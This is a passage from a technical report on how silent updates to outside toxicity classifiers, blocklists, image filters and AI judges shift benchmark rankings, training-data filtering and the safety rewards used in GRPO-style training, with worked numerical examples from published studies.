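But RealToxicityPrompts deliberately collected sentences that the old version of Perspective had scored highly, and some of those high scores were mistakes. Almost any new version would correct some of these mistakes and so lower the scores. A random sample of web text would contain far fewer such sentences, so the churn and the imbalance would probably be smaller. This selection is unlikely to explain everything, because toxicity results also mostly fell when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text written by language models, which nobody had chosen for its high scores.

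### Rankings that moved without new text

Some of the model-written text came from HELM, the test suite that relied on Perspective to compare language models. HELM had tested 37 models by then. Each had continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts five times, and the main measure, the toxic fraction, was the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic. HELM's operators added models over several months and kept each model's original scores, so the ranking could mix results from different versions of Perspective.

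Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's `text-curie-001` moved the most, from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, but many models had results in that range. Although the toxic fraction of Microsoft's `TNLGv2_7B` stayed at 0.096, it dropped two places because other models overtook it.

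HELM was less than six months old at the time. The results for the most recently added models did not change, as expected if Perspective had last changed before HELM tested them. The least toxic models, most of them made by the researchers' own company, Cohere, also moved little. The outdated results could have misled someone comparing models in the middle of the list, but someone choosing from the top would have made much the same choice with updated ones.

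Another problem arises when researchers rescore the continuations but keep the old scores for the prompts. HELM reports toxic and non-toxic prompts separately, and the ranking above is for prompts labelled toxic in 2020. By 2023, Perspective no longer scored many of these prompts as toxic. Removing them leaves a harsher set, which leads the models to write more toxic text. For `text-curie-001`, rescoring only the continuations lowered the toxic fraction from the published 0.107 to 0.090, but rescoring the prompts as well raised it to 0.128. Pozzobon and colleagues consider only 0.128 correct, but reusing old prompt scores was standard practice.

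Pozzobon and colleagues found a larger change with UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic. UDDIA's published expected maximum toxicity was 33.2 percent. This measure is the average, across prompts, of the highest Perspective score among the 25 continuations a model writes for each prompt. A few months later, the same text scored 23.6 percent. They found no announcement from Perspective that would explain so large a difference.

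The UDDIA paper scored its own method but took the scores for competing methods from an earlier paper, which had used an older version of Perspective. Part of UDDIA's apparent advantage could therefore have come from the difference between the two versions. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the methods together, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to its competitors than in the original paper, and DAPT, a competing method, looked less toxic.

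### Changes in other commercial services

*HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) suggests that such changes are common beyond Perspective. It contains 1,761,417 results, collected between 2020 and 2022 by sending the same inputs to commercial services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others at intervals of several months to two years. The services' six tasks included speech recognition, image labelling and judging whether a review is positive or negative. None of the tasks was toxicity detection, so the figures show how commercial classifiers behave in general.

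The researchers tested 63 pairs of a service and a dataset, and performance shifted in more than 60 percent of them. Each service appears in three or four pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Baidu's sentiment classifier, however, gave the same answers on all four of its datasets throughout the study.

Unlike Pozzobon and colleagues, the HAPI researchers had correct answers for every input, so they could compare the number of changed answers with the change in accuracy. They report "prediction overlap", the share of answers that stayed the same, which is one minus churn. On 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, the accuracy of IBM's speech service rose from 74.7 to 78.0 percent between 2020 and 2021, but 20.6 percent of its answers changed. Some changes corrected mistakes, some introduced new ones, and some replaced one wrong digit with another.

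On film reviews, about 10 percent of the answers from Amazon's sentiment service changed, while its accuracy fell by only about 1 point, from 79 to 78 percent. The service had only two possible answers, so every change either fixed an error or created one. If the 10 percent and 1 point figures are exact, 4.5 percent of the answers went from wrong to right and 5.5 percent went from right to wrong. A user who saw only the accuracy would reasonably conclude that the service had barely changed.

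A service's average performance can also improve on one dataset while getting worse on another. Between 2020 and 2022, the performance of Google's image service fell by 1 percent on one collection of photographs and rose by 3.7 percent on another. A supplier that tested an update only on the second collection could truthfully report an improvement, even though a user with images like those in the first would get worse results.

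The most extreme case was EPixel, an image-labelling service. On a collection of over 100,000 photographs, more than 70 percent of its results changed and its accuracy dropped by more than 20 percent. The 70 percent figure is less alarming than it looks, because the service returns a set of labels for each photograph and adding or removing even one label counts as a change. But the drop in accuracy was serious, and Google's service, which had been less accurate in 2020, overtook EPixel.

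Scores can also change while the answers stay the same. The average confidence of Microsoft's speech service rose by about 30 percent between 2020 and 2021, while its accuracy fell slightly. Suppose a company accepts every answer with a confidence above 0.9 and has a person check the rest. After an update like this, the person would check fewer answers even though more of the service's answers were wrong. Counting changed answers would not reveal the change in confidence, so a user with a custom threshold needs to compare the scores too.

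The HAPI researchers originally tested most services at intervals of a year or more, which shows that a service changed but not when. When they added a round in August 2022, they found that the accuracy of IBM's tool for finding names in text had fallen from 50 to 45 percent on one dataset since March. A filter that runs every day needs more frequent checks. For instance, its user can repeatedly score a fixed set of inputs, called a canary set.

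### Whether the new scores are better

Pozzobon and colleagues measured how much Perspective's scores changed, but not whether they became more accurate, which would have required people to label the prompts. Many of the largest changes look like corrections. The new version lowered the score of a prompt beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals" from 0.84 to 0.11, "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02, and a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, from 0.87 to 0.01. It also caught crude insults that the old version had missed, and raised the score of one prompt containing an obvious obscenity from 0.11 to 0.89.

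These examples come from the ten largest changes in each direction, so they may not represent the other 10,000 or so. Words such as "black", "white" and "sex" were common among the prompts that stopped counting as toxic. Jigsaw had been trying to stop Perspective from penalising harmless mentions of identity, and this may be the result. The new version could also have been missing real abuse that used the same words. If people labelled a few hundred of these prompts without seeing either score, their labels would give a reasonable estimate of how often the prompts were harmless and how often they were abusive.

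Even if every change were a correction, the old and new scores would not be comparable, and `text-curie-001` would still have moved twelve places without generating any new text. For a filter or a guardrail, however, it matters a great deal whether the new decisions are better. A user who measures 10 percent churn has a reason to examine the changed decisions, but not yet a reason to reject the update.

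Hartmann and colleagues' 2026 archive includes a third set of scores for RealToxicityPrompts, but they have not yet measured how far the scores have moved. Researchers can still do this from the saved files and ask people to label the prompts whose scores changed. They will not be able to score new text with Perspective after it closes.

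## Filtering training data with someone else's classifier

Researchers who scored a test suite with an old version of a classifier can rescore it and correct their results. Correction is harder for developers who filtered training data with that version, because their model has already trained on the documents that passed and not on the rest.

### One filtering run

The developer's program sends each document to the classifier and compares the returned score with the threshold. It either drops flagged documents or tags them so that someone can decide later whether to use them. The developer then trains a model on the remaining documents.

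Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit missing from its documentation. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, count 156 billion words and punctuation marks in C4's 365 million documents, an average of about 430 each, so 501 characters would cover roughly a quarter of a typical document. A developer who sent whole documents, instead of splitting them and combining the scores, would have scored most of them on their opening text alone.

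Suppose a developer has one billion documents and a classifier that flags 4 percent of them. When the developer has filtered half the documents, the supplier replaces the classifier with a version that flags only 2 percent.

| Classifier used | Documents dropped | Documents kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old version throughout | 40 million | 960 million |
| New version throughout | 20 million | 980 million |
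| Old version for the first half, new version for the second | 30 million | 970 million |

If the update only removed flags, the two versions classify 20 million documents differently. The developer has dropped about 10 million of these and kept the rest, depending only on whether the program reached them before or after the update. A single classifier could also have produced the overall flag rate of 3 percent, so the developer may never notice the inconsistency.

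The order of the documents matters too. If the developer shuffled them first, the model gets half as much of the disputed text. But if the developer processed them in date order, and the disputed documents include many harmless discussions of same-sex marriage, the corpus might contain few such discussions from before 2019 and many from after it. The model would then learn from text that misrepresents what people used to write about.

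The disagreement could also be larger, because the new version may add flags as well as drop them. If it dropped 30 million of the old flags and added 10 million new ones, the total would fall by 20 million, but the versions would disagree about 40 million documents.

### Why a bad filter is hard to repair

A developer who kept the flagged documents can rescore the whole first half with the new version and get a consistent corpus. A developer who deleted them can rescore only the documents that passed. This can remove more documents but cannot restore any, so the 10 million disputed documents from the first half stay missing. The developer could collect the pages again and repeat every processing step, but Dodge and colleagues write that just running the public scripts that recreate C4 costs thousands of dollars. The developer cannot use the old version for the second half if the supplier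 no longer offers it.

Correcting a training corpus does not change a model already trained on the old version. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that training the base model took more than 90 percent of all the computing used. Few developers would repeat that training because of a faulty filter. They could train the finished model further on the missing documents, but this may not be enough. Longpre and colleagues found that later training did not make up for pretraining data from the wrong years, though they did not test whether it can make up for documents that a filter removed.

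Old filtering decisions also last because people keep using old models. Longpre and colleagues estimate that in April 2023, variants of four models pretrained before 2020 made up about 58 percent of all model downloads from Hugging Face. One of the four was T5, which Google trained on C4 after filtering it with the word list.

Saving the raw scores would make some repairs much easier. A developer who saved only "flagged" or "not flagged" has to score everything again to apply a different threshold. For its LAION-400M image dataset, LAION published three labels for sexual or otherwise unsuitable images: "unlikely", "unsure" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). For the later LAION-2B-en, it published a number between 0 and 1. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) compares these ratings with hateful captions only for LAION-2B-en, because the three labels for LAION-400M ruled out an analysis based on scores.

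The date of each score would show which documents the developer had processed before an update. The version matters even for a downloaded classifier, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues let users choose among three variants of Detoxify. These records take little space. A billion scores at four bytes each come to 4 gigabytes, whereas C4, with about a third as many documents, takes up 305 gigabytes compressed. The developer also has to keep the flagged documents, or a way to find them again. But saved scores don't help with new documents if the supplier has withdrawn the classifier.

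### What toxicity filters do to a model

Two sets of experiments at Google and DeepMind measured how filtering C4 with Perspective affects a model. Both compared thresholds, and neither tested an update to the classifier. The results are still relevant to updates because a change in scores can have the same effect as a change in threshold. If every score rose by 0.1, a threshold of 0.3 would remove the same documents that a threshold of 0.2 had removed before.

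For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters each, one on C4 and the others on three filtered versions of it. They had each model continue each prompt from RealToxicityPrompts 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Perspective threshold | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation after a toxic prompt | Toxic continuation after a non-toxic prompt |
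|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |

Human raters agreed that filtering made the models less toxic. But the strictest filter made the model much worse at predicting text, about as bad as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1 to 34.9 percent. Some of this loss may come from less varied data, since the filter removed 78 percent of the documents.

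The raters also found that after strong measures against toxicity, most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 were not toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2 percent contained the word "gay".

Filters this strict are very sensitive to changes in the classifier. DeepMind kept 209 million documents at a threshold of 0.1 and 78 million at 0.05. If an update had lowered every score by 0.05, the stricter filter would have let through another 131 million documents. Real updates do not move every score equally, and low scores may move less than high ones. Still, the average score in RealToxicityPrompts fell by 0.10 between 2020 and 2023, so a shift of 0.05 is plausible.

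Longpre and colleagues used higher thresholds. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. When they filtered C4 at a threshold of 0.95, they kept 98 percent of the data and the average result on question-answering tests rose by only 0.2 percent. At 0.7 they kept 86 percent and the result fell by 1.2 percent, and at 0.3 they kept 61 percent and it fell by 2.7 percent.

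They acknowledge that the smaller amount of data could explain the decline. But removing low-quality documents improved the average even though it also shrank the dataset. An "inverse" filter, which removed the 8 percent of the data with the lowest toxicity scores, also improved the average. The effect of a filter therefore depends on which data it removes as well as how much.

The more strictly Longpre and colleagues filtered the training data, the less toxic text their models wrote, although the researchers too used Perspective to measure this. Stricter filtering also made the models worse at recognising toxic text, which is a problem for a developer who wants to build a toxicity classifier on top of the filtered model. For that purpose, the inverse filter gave the best results on every dataset.

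The two teams got very different results from the same classifier. DeepMind reports that 0.6 percent of C4's documents scored 0.5 or more, but Longpre and colleagues removed 24 percent of the data at that threshold. Longpre and colleagues used a copy of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, which explains at most 8 percentage points of the gap. They may also have measured the share of text rather than the share of documents, and toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as the average. The teams could have divided long documents differently, or Jigsaw could have retrained Perspective between the two studies, which a reader cannot check without version numbers.

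### Bias and change do different harm

A biased classifier does harm even if nobody ever updates it. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) tested four ways of making the language model GPT-2 less toxic, all using comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One method, PPLM, which steers the model away from toxic text as it writes, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-Aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

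A second method, GeDi, let Xu and colleagues adjust how strongly they steered the model. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-Aligned English. At the strongest setting they tested, it was almost 400 times as high. They blame the labels, because annotators who did not know African-American English mistook harmless phrases for abuse, and because words for minority groups often appeared in comments attacking those groups.

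Hartmann and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' study as evidence that filtering with Perspective removes minority speech from training data. The evidence is indirect, because Xu and colleagues did not filter any pretraining data. The closest they came was training a finished model further on non-toxic comments. DeepMind tested the claim more directly. Filtering worsened predictions for every group the researchers examined, but more for African-American English than for White-Aligned English, and more for text about actresses than about male actors.

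Classifiers can be biased against languages as well as dialects. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective would flag about four times as many tweets for moderation in German as it would if the same tweets were translated into English. A developer who used one threshold for a multilingual corpus could therefore lose far more of the German text than the English. The *Apertus* rule of dropping the top 5 percent in each language would avoid this, but it assumes that every language has the same share of toxic documents.

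When a model handles a community's language badly, the cause may be a quality filter rather than a toxicity filter. *SLAyiNG* (2025), a study of queer slang, looked at a model trained on the Dolma corpus. How well the model predicted slang terms correlated with the terms' scores on Dolma's quality filter, but not significantly with their toxicity scores. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that auditing the toxicity classifier alone could miss the cause.

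A developer can detect changes in a classifier by rescoring the same text, but measuring bias requires comparing the classifier's decisions about different groups with the judgment of human readers. The remedies for change and bias can conflict. Suppose that, halfway through filtering a corpus, an update stops the classifier from flagging harmless sentences about gay people. Going back to the old version would make the corpus consistent but remove those harmless sentences from the second half. Rescoring the first half with the new version would be better, provided the developer had kept the documents.

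### Word lists, web addresses and image filters

The word list used to filter C4 is an example of how an external filter can introduce bias without changing. Dodge and colleagues report that its original purpose was to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. They applied C4's other filters without the list and got 395 million documents, 30 million more than in the standard version. They then grouped 100,000 of the excluded documents by topic and found that only 31 percent were in groups of largely sexual material. Other groups covered science, medicine, law and politics.

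The list removed 42 percent of the documents that a language tool classified as African-American English and 32 percent of those it classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent for White-aligned English. The tool was trained on tweets and may have misclassified some web pages, but such errors alone are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Dodge and colleagues advise against using such lists to filter web text. They also published a version of C4 made without the list, so later developers can restore the documents it removed.

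In 2026, Stranisci and colleagues compared the same list with three other filters on newer web text. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list flagged 76.8 percent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators checked 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of what the filters flagged. The researchers had chosen many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the figure for ordinary text could be lower.

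Blocklists of web addresses remove pages even earlier. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used a combined list of 4.6 million domains to discard pages before extracting any text, so those pages have no classifier scores to save.

According to *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), Fabrice Prigent updates the UT1 list two or three times a week, and its adult section had about 3.7 million entries. Schools usually use the list to control internet access, and it has separate sections for subjects such as gambling and blogs. *FLUX* (2026) describes a web-text pipeline that rejects any domain found in at least one section. If the developers loaded every section, they would have dropped a harmless page because it was on a listed blog site. Filtering with the list removed 12,057 documents, or 0.26 percent of the text.

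A developer who recorded the date may be able to recover the version of the list from that date. *Is Protective DNS Blocking the Wild West?* (2025), a study of internet security lists, uses the malware section of Prigent's list partly because its earlier versions are archived. Recovering earlier versions of the other sections would require a similar archive.

Image datasets rely heavily on CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a caption matches a picture. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) explains that LAION used CLIP to score each image-caption pair and kept the pairs that scored above a threshold. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M and 0.28 for LAION-2B-en. LAION started with about 50 billion pairs for its largest dataset and ended with 5.8 billion, mostly because of this filtering.

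These thresholds work only with a particular CLIP model. Another dataset, DataComp, kept the 30 percent of pairs with the highest scores, which meant a cut-off of 0.281 with one CLIP model and 0.243 with a larger one. A developer who switched to the larger model but left the threshold at 0.28 would lose pairs unnecessarily. *LAION-400M* (2021) includes the similarity score for every pair, so users can raise the threshold, but they cannot lower it without collecting the discarded pairs again.

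OpenAI's CLIP is also part of the safety filters. *LAION-5B* (2022) says the team avoided commercial tools to keep everything open source, and trained its own detector of sexual images on CLIP's output. *DataComp* (2023) uses a modified version of that detector, and its developers chose the threshold using 40,000 images labeled by Google's SafeSearch. DataComp's image filter therefore depends on OpenAI, LAION and Google, although running it requires only the model files and the threshold.

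*MONET* (2026), a newer image dataset, uses two outside detectors and an internal one, and removes an image if any of them flags it. This removed 1.19 million images. Under this rule, a detector that becomes more lenient does little harm if the others still flag the same images. But if one becomes too strict, the pipeline removes every image that detector flags, even when the other two don't flag it.

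### Five recent open pipelines

Open pipelines that developers documented in 2025 or 2026 include Apertus, Olmo 3 and FLUX. They also include *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, and *Common Corpus* (2025), for which the company PleIAs built a toxicity classifier called Celadon. The table covers the filters meant to remove toxic or adult material.

| Pipeline | Safety filter and its maker | Version stated | Could an outsider rerun it? |
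|---|---|---|---|
| *Apertus* | The project's own toxicity classifiers for nine languages | No number, but the files are public | Yes, with the published code and classifiers |
| *Olmo 3* | An "expanded blocklist" of spam and adult sites | No date in the main description | Only with the same list |
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | Two toxicity classifiers from the Dolma project | Toolkit named, without a number | Yes, and the unfiltered text is public |
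| *Common Corpus* | Celadon, by PleIAs | No number, but the file is public | Partly, because PleIAs filtered the text before release |
| *FLUX* | The UT1 blocklist and three lists of words in web addresses | No date in the description of the filter | Only with copies of the lists from the right date |

None of the five open projects describes sending documents to a hosted classifier. Once the developers had their files and lists, no supplier could change the filter partway through filtering, which is an improvement on using Perspective. But open projects are the most likely to choose tools that others can rerun, so these five are weak evidence about companies that keep their filters secret.

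Most of the remaining dependence is indirect. The Dolma classifiers were trained on comments that Jigsaw had labelled. PleIAs had people label a small sample, used it to refine a prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, and then used that model to label the rest. Celadon was trained on 600,000 of the resulting examples and takes 5 minutes to score 100,000 texts, compared with 3.4 hours for Llama. The Apertus team then trained its own classifiers on PleIAs's labels, so Llama's mistakes could have reached Apertus even though the team never used Llama as a filter. A later version of Llama would leave those labels unchanged, including any errors in them.

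Rerunning a filter also requires knowing which documents went through it. The Apertus team did not apply its toxicity classifiers to code, mathematics or two collections of educational web pages, because it considered them already filtered. One of these collections, FineWeb-Edu, supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion of the model's 15 trillion training tokens (words or parts of words). Running the published classifiers on all the English text would therefore remove documents that Apertus was trained on.

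Common Pile is the easiest of the five to check because an outsider can run the Dolma classifiers on the unfiltered text, compare the result with the published training data, and try another threshold or classifier. With Common Corpus, an outsider could find more text to remove, but would need the original collections to see what Celadon had already removed.

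## Outside classifiers and judges as reward signals

A developer who has kept the filtered documents can score them again if the classifier changes. Rewards are harder to correct, because each score changes the model, and the changed model writes the next answers. If the classifier changes halfway through training, the developer could rescore the early answers to find which rewards would differ, but to undo their effect, the developer would have to go back to an earlier copy of the model and repeat the training from there.

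### From a score to a reward

A developer can subtract the harm score itself from the reward, or subtract a fixed penalty from any answer that scores above a threshold.

Many recent safety-training methods then compare answers with one another, using an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, often eight, and the classifier scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The standard formula, given by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, also divides by the group's standard deviation:

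advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here rᵢ is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The division changes the size of the advantages but not their signs, so the following example leaves it out.

Suppose four answers have harm scores of 0.62, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20, and any score above 0.5 brings a penalty of 1. The supplier then releases an update that lowers every score by 0.10.

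| Answer | Old score | Old reward | Old advantage | New score | New reward | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.62 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.52 | −1 | −0.75 |
| Second | 0.55 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.45 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Third | 0.45 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.20 | 0 | +0.5 | 0.10 | 0 | +0.25 |

Training used to discourage the second answer and now encourages it as strongly as the fourth. The third and fourth answers get half as much encouragement as before, even though their rewards have not changed, because the group's average reward has risen.

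If the developer subtracts the score instead, the same update has no effect. The old rewards are −0.62, −0.55, −0.45 and −0.20, and their average is −0.455, so the advantages are −0.165, −0.095, +0.005 and +0.255. Lowering every score by 0.10 raises every reward and their average by 0.10, so the advantages stay the same. This holds only if the same version of the classifier scores the whole group. If the update arrived after the classifier had scored the first two answers, the other two would get an undeserved 0.10 increase in reward.

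An uneven shift does not cancel out. Suppose the update lowers the first answer's score from 0.62 to 0.47 and leaves the others unchanged. The advantages become −0.053, −0.133, −0.033 and +0.218. The second answer is now the worst, and training slightly discourages the third, which it used to encourage slightly, although neither score has changed.

Updates to AI judges shift scores unevenly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) compared date-stamped versions of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, as judges of the same items. The update changed 27.3 percent of the selections in the top 30 percent, whereas a uniform shift in scores would have changed none. Running GPT-5.5 twice changed 18.2 percent through ordinary inconsistency, so the update itself accounts for about nine percentage points.

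Users cannot safely predict the direction of a judge's next shift from its last one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that the update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted the judge's severity by 45 points. The update to 4.6 shifted it by 133 points, or two-thirds of a grade step on each of five criteria, in the opposite direction. A developer who adjusted a threshold after the first update would have had to reverse the adjustment after the second.

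A penalty above a threshold can also stop teaching the model anything. If the update in the example had lowered every score by 0.15, all four answers would have escaped the penalty and all four advantages would be zero. The same happens if the classifier flags every answer. In preliminary tests with eight answers per prompt, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups were entirely unsafe. They give the probability that a group of G answers contains both safe and unsafe ones, where p is the probability that any one answer is safe:

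P(mixed group) = 1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

In practice, p is the probability that the classifier calls an answer safe. With eight answers per group, 57 percent of groups are mixed if p is 0.1, but only 8 percent if p is 0.01. A stricter version of the classifier could therefore remove most of the training signal on difficult prompts, where it is most needed. Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe answers became more varied during training. They attribute this to the entropy bonus, a common extra term that rewards variety and still applies when the safety signal has disappeared.

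### Recipes that borrow a safety score

Perspective supplied rewards in earlier work on making language models less toxic. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) set the reward at 1 minus the Perspective score of the model's output. In a second method, the researchers called Perspective after every sentence and rewarded the sentence by how much it lowered the score. The model learned in fewer steps this way, but an update to Perspective between two calls would distort the reward. If the text so far scored 0.40 and the updated classifier would score it 0.30, a next sentence that doesn't affect the score would receive a reward of 0.10 because the classifier changed.

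*Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) used the same basic reward with 85,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and also measured the results with Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues found that Perspective's scores for those prompts fell over the years, so two teams that used "1 minus Perspective" at different times could have given different rewards to the same text.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's moderation service similarly in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. They trained a small model to reason about whether a request was harmful before answering it. For harmful prompts, the reward depended on the highest score that the service gave the answer in any category. If that score was below 0.1, the answer got the full reward of 1. Otherwise, it got 1 minus the score. For harmless prompts, a downloadable reward model called GRM scored how well the answer did the task.

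Even a uniform shift in scores can change the relative rewards under this rule. Answers scoring 0.12 and 0.05 get rewards of 0.88 and 1. If an update lowers both scores by 0.03, both answers get 1, and the safer answer no longer earns a higher reward. A new category could also lower the reward without changing any existing score, because the rule uses the highest score across all categories.

Kim and colleagues identify the classifier only as the "Moderation API" and cite OpenAI's 2023 paper about it, so readers cannot tell whether the rewards came from OpenAI's older text model or the multimodal model it released in 2024. An update to the classifier during any one run was unlikely, since a run took only 5 to 10 hours. But the researchers compared models trained on five mixtures of harmful and harmless prompts, with and without reasoning. An update between runs could have looked like an effect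 of the mixture or of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues used ArmoRM, a downloadable reward model from another research group, which gives separate scores for safety, utility and honesty. For harmful prompts, the reward is the safety score. For harmless prompts, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores, so that the model gains little from a safe but useless answer. Under this rule, a uniform drop of 0.09 in safety scores would lower some rewards by 0.09 and others by only 0.03, so the drop would not cancel out.

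*IntentionReasoner* (2025) trained a model to rewrite risky queries, used the open guard model WildGuard to score the rewritten queries for safety, and based a reward model on a second outside model.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) compares several safety rewards, including the probability reported by a judge called Jev and the same judge's verdict at a threshold of 0.5. Other conditions replace Jev with WildGuard or use OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to judge some or all answers to harmful prompts. The researchers kept Jev for detecting refusals because GPT-4o mini was right on only 27 to 37 percent of the refusal items on which Jev was uncertain. A replacement judge can therefore fail on cases where a developer might want a second opinion.

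| Recipe | Outside source of the safety score | Name given for it | Can the supplier change it during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | OpenAI's moderation service | Moderation API | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | ArmoRM | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | No, if the team runs a saved copy |
| *IntentionReasoner* | WildGuard | WildGuard | No, if the team runs a saved copy |
| *Jev-as-a-Reward* | WildGuard or GPT-4o mini, in some conditions | WildGuard, gpt-4o-mini | Yes for GPT-4o mini, no for a saved copy of WildGuard |

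None of these names includes a date or a file revision. For a downloaded model, a checksum would identify the file the team used. GPT-4o mini had a dated name available, `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18`. *Jev-as-a-Reward* does include a section on revalidating the reward when somebody updates or replaces the judge.

### A GPT-4o judge in May and June

A judge model's behavior may change even when its name specifies a dated version. Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports that one such judge behaved completely differently a month later.

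In Liu's experiment, an agent chose among 11 answering strategies, such as working step by step or citing evidence. In each round, the language model DeepSeek-chat answered a task once with the chosen strategy and once with a fixed one, and a judge picked the better answer. A win raised the chosen strategy's weight and a loss lowered it, and the agent was more likely to choose strategies with higher weights. Over many rounds, the agent's choices came to reflect the judge's preferences.

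Liu measured how far habits from one kind of task carried over to another. One set of strategy weights, w_V, came from practice on visual tasks alone, which most of the judges, including GPT-4o, received as text. Another set, w_TV, came from practice on text tasks followed by the visual ones. The coupling is the distance between the two sets, relative to the size of the first:

γ = ‖w_TV − w_V‖ / ‖w_V‖

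The double bars stand for ordinary geometric length. A coupling of 0 means the text tasks left no trace, and Liu counts anything above 0.5 as strong.

In May 2026, eight runs with the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` gave a mean coupling of 1.176, with individual results from 0.738 to 1.741. In June, Liu repeated the eight runs with the same snapshot name and procedure, and every run gave a coupling of 0.000. Liu concludes that a silent model update is the only plausible explanation.

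The difference is far too large to be chance, but there are other plausible explanations. Exact zeros are suspicious because the agent picks its strategies partly at random, so two separate rounds of practice should almost never end with identical weights, even if GPT-4o had lost all its preferences. A run would produce identical weights if the weights never moved, for instance because the program could not read the judge's replies. In a separate test with GPT-4o, Liu found equal weights for all strategies and an accuracy of zero, and excluded the result as a data artifact. Zeros also turned up in 83 percent of the runs with one Qwen judge and 97 percent of those in which DeepSeek judged its own answers.

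Liu also reached GPT-4o through api2d, an intermediary, in both months. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model endpoints at three unofficial resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from its answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test GPT-4o and withheld the resellers' names, so their audit supports no definite conclusion about api2d. It does show that customers of such resellers may not get the model they requested.

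The strongest evidence against an update by OpenAI comes from Liu's later runs. On 27 June, Liu tested the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and five runs gave a mean coupling of 1.254, with no zeros. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, it would have had to change it back within weeks. A fault at api2d or in the earlier June runs fits the results more easily. The paper describes this check inconsistently, calling a DMXAPI test a completed replication through the official API in one passage and stating in another that no official replication was attempted.

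A silent update is therefore possible but unproven. This is also a single case, and it concerns a judge rather than a training run. The judge changed how often an agent used certain prompts, but the parameters of the model that wrote the answers stayed the same. Developers who use a hosted judge as a reward should record which service supplied the model as well as the snapshot's name, because version pinning controls only the name a program requests, and an intermediary can still send the request to a different model.

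### No documented case of a spoiled run

There is no known published case of a supplier's classifier update spoiling a safety-training run in progress. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because a team that used a hosted classifier and saved neither the answers nor their scores could easily mistake the effect of an update for ordinary progress or an ordinary setback. Short runs and downloaded classifiers limit the risk of a mid-run update.

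Rewards can change a lot even when the judge is not updated. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) describes training an image model for virtual clothes fitting, with a judge that marked each picture against a checklist. The judge failed 11 percent of the items in the first five steps, 3 percent at iteration 40 and 19 percent by the end. The researchers attribute part of this change to the judge giving different verdicts on pictures of similar quality. Rescoring a saved set of early outputs would help a developer tell whether the judge or the model has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) tests a method for doing this, partly by replacing the judge with a smaller model to imitate a version change.

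The nearest documented parallel to a mid-run update comes from outside safety training. In *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model revised the weights in a reward formula while cooperating agents were learning. The system stored up to 5,000 past episodes with their original rewards and reused them in training, so each batch mixed rewards from different formulas. The shifting part of the reward was only about 5 percent as large as the main part, but the paper attributes the failure of training to that part's instability.

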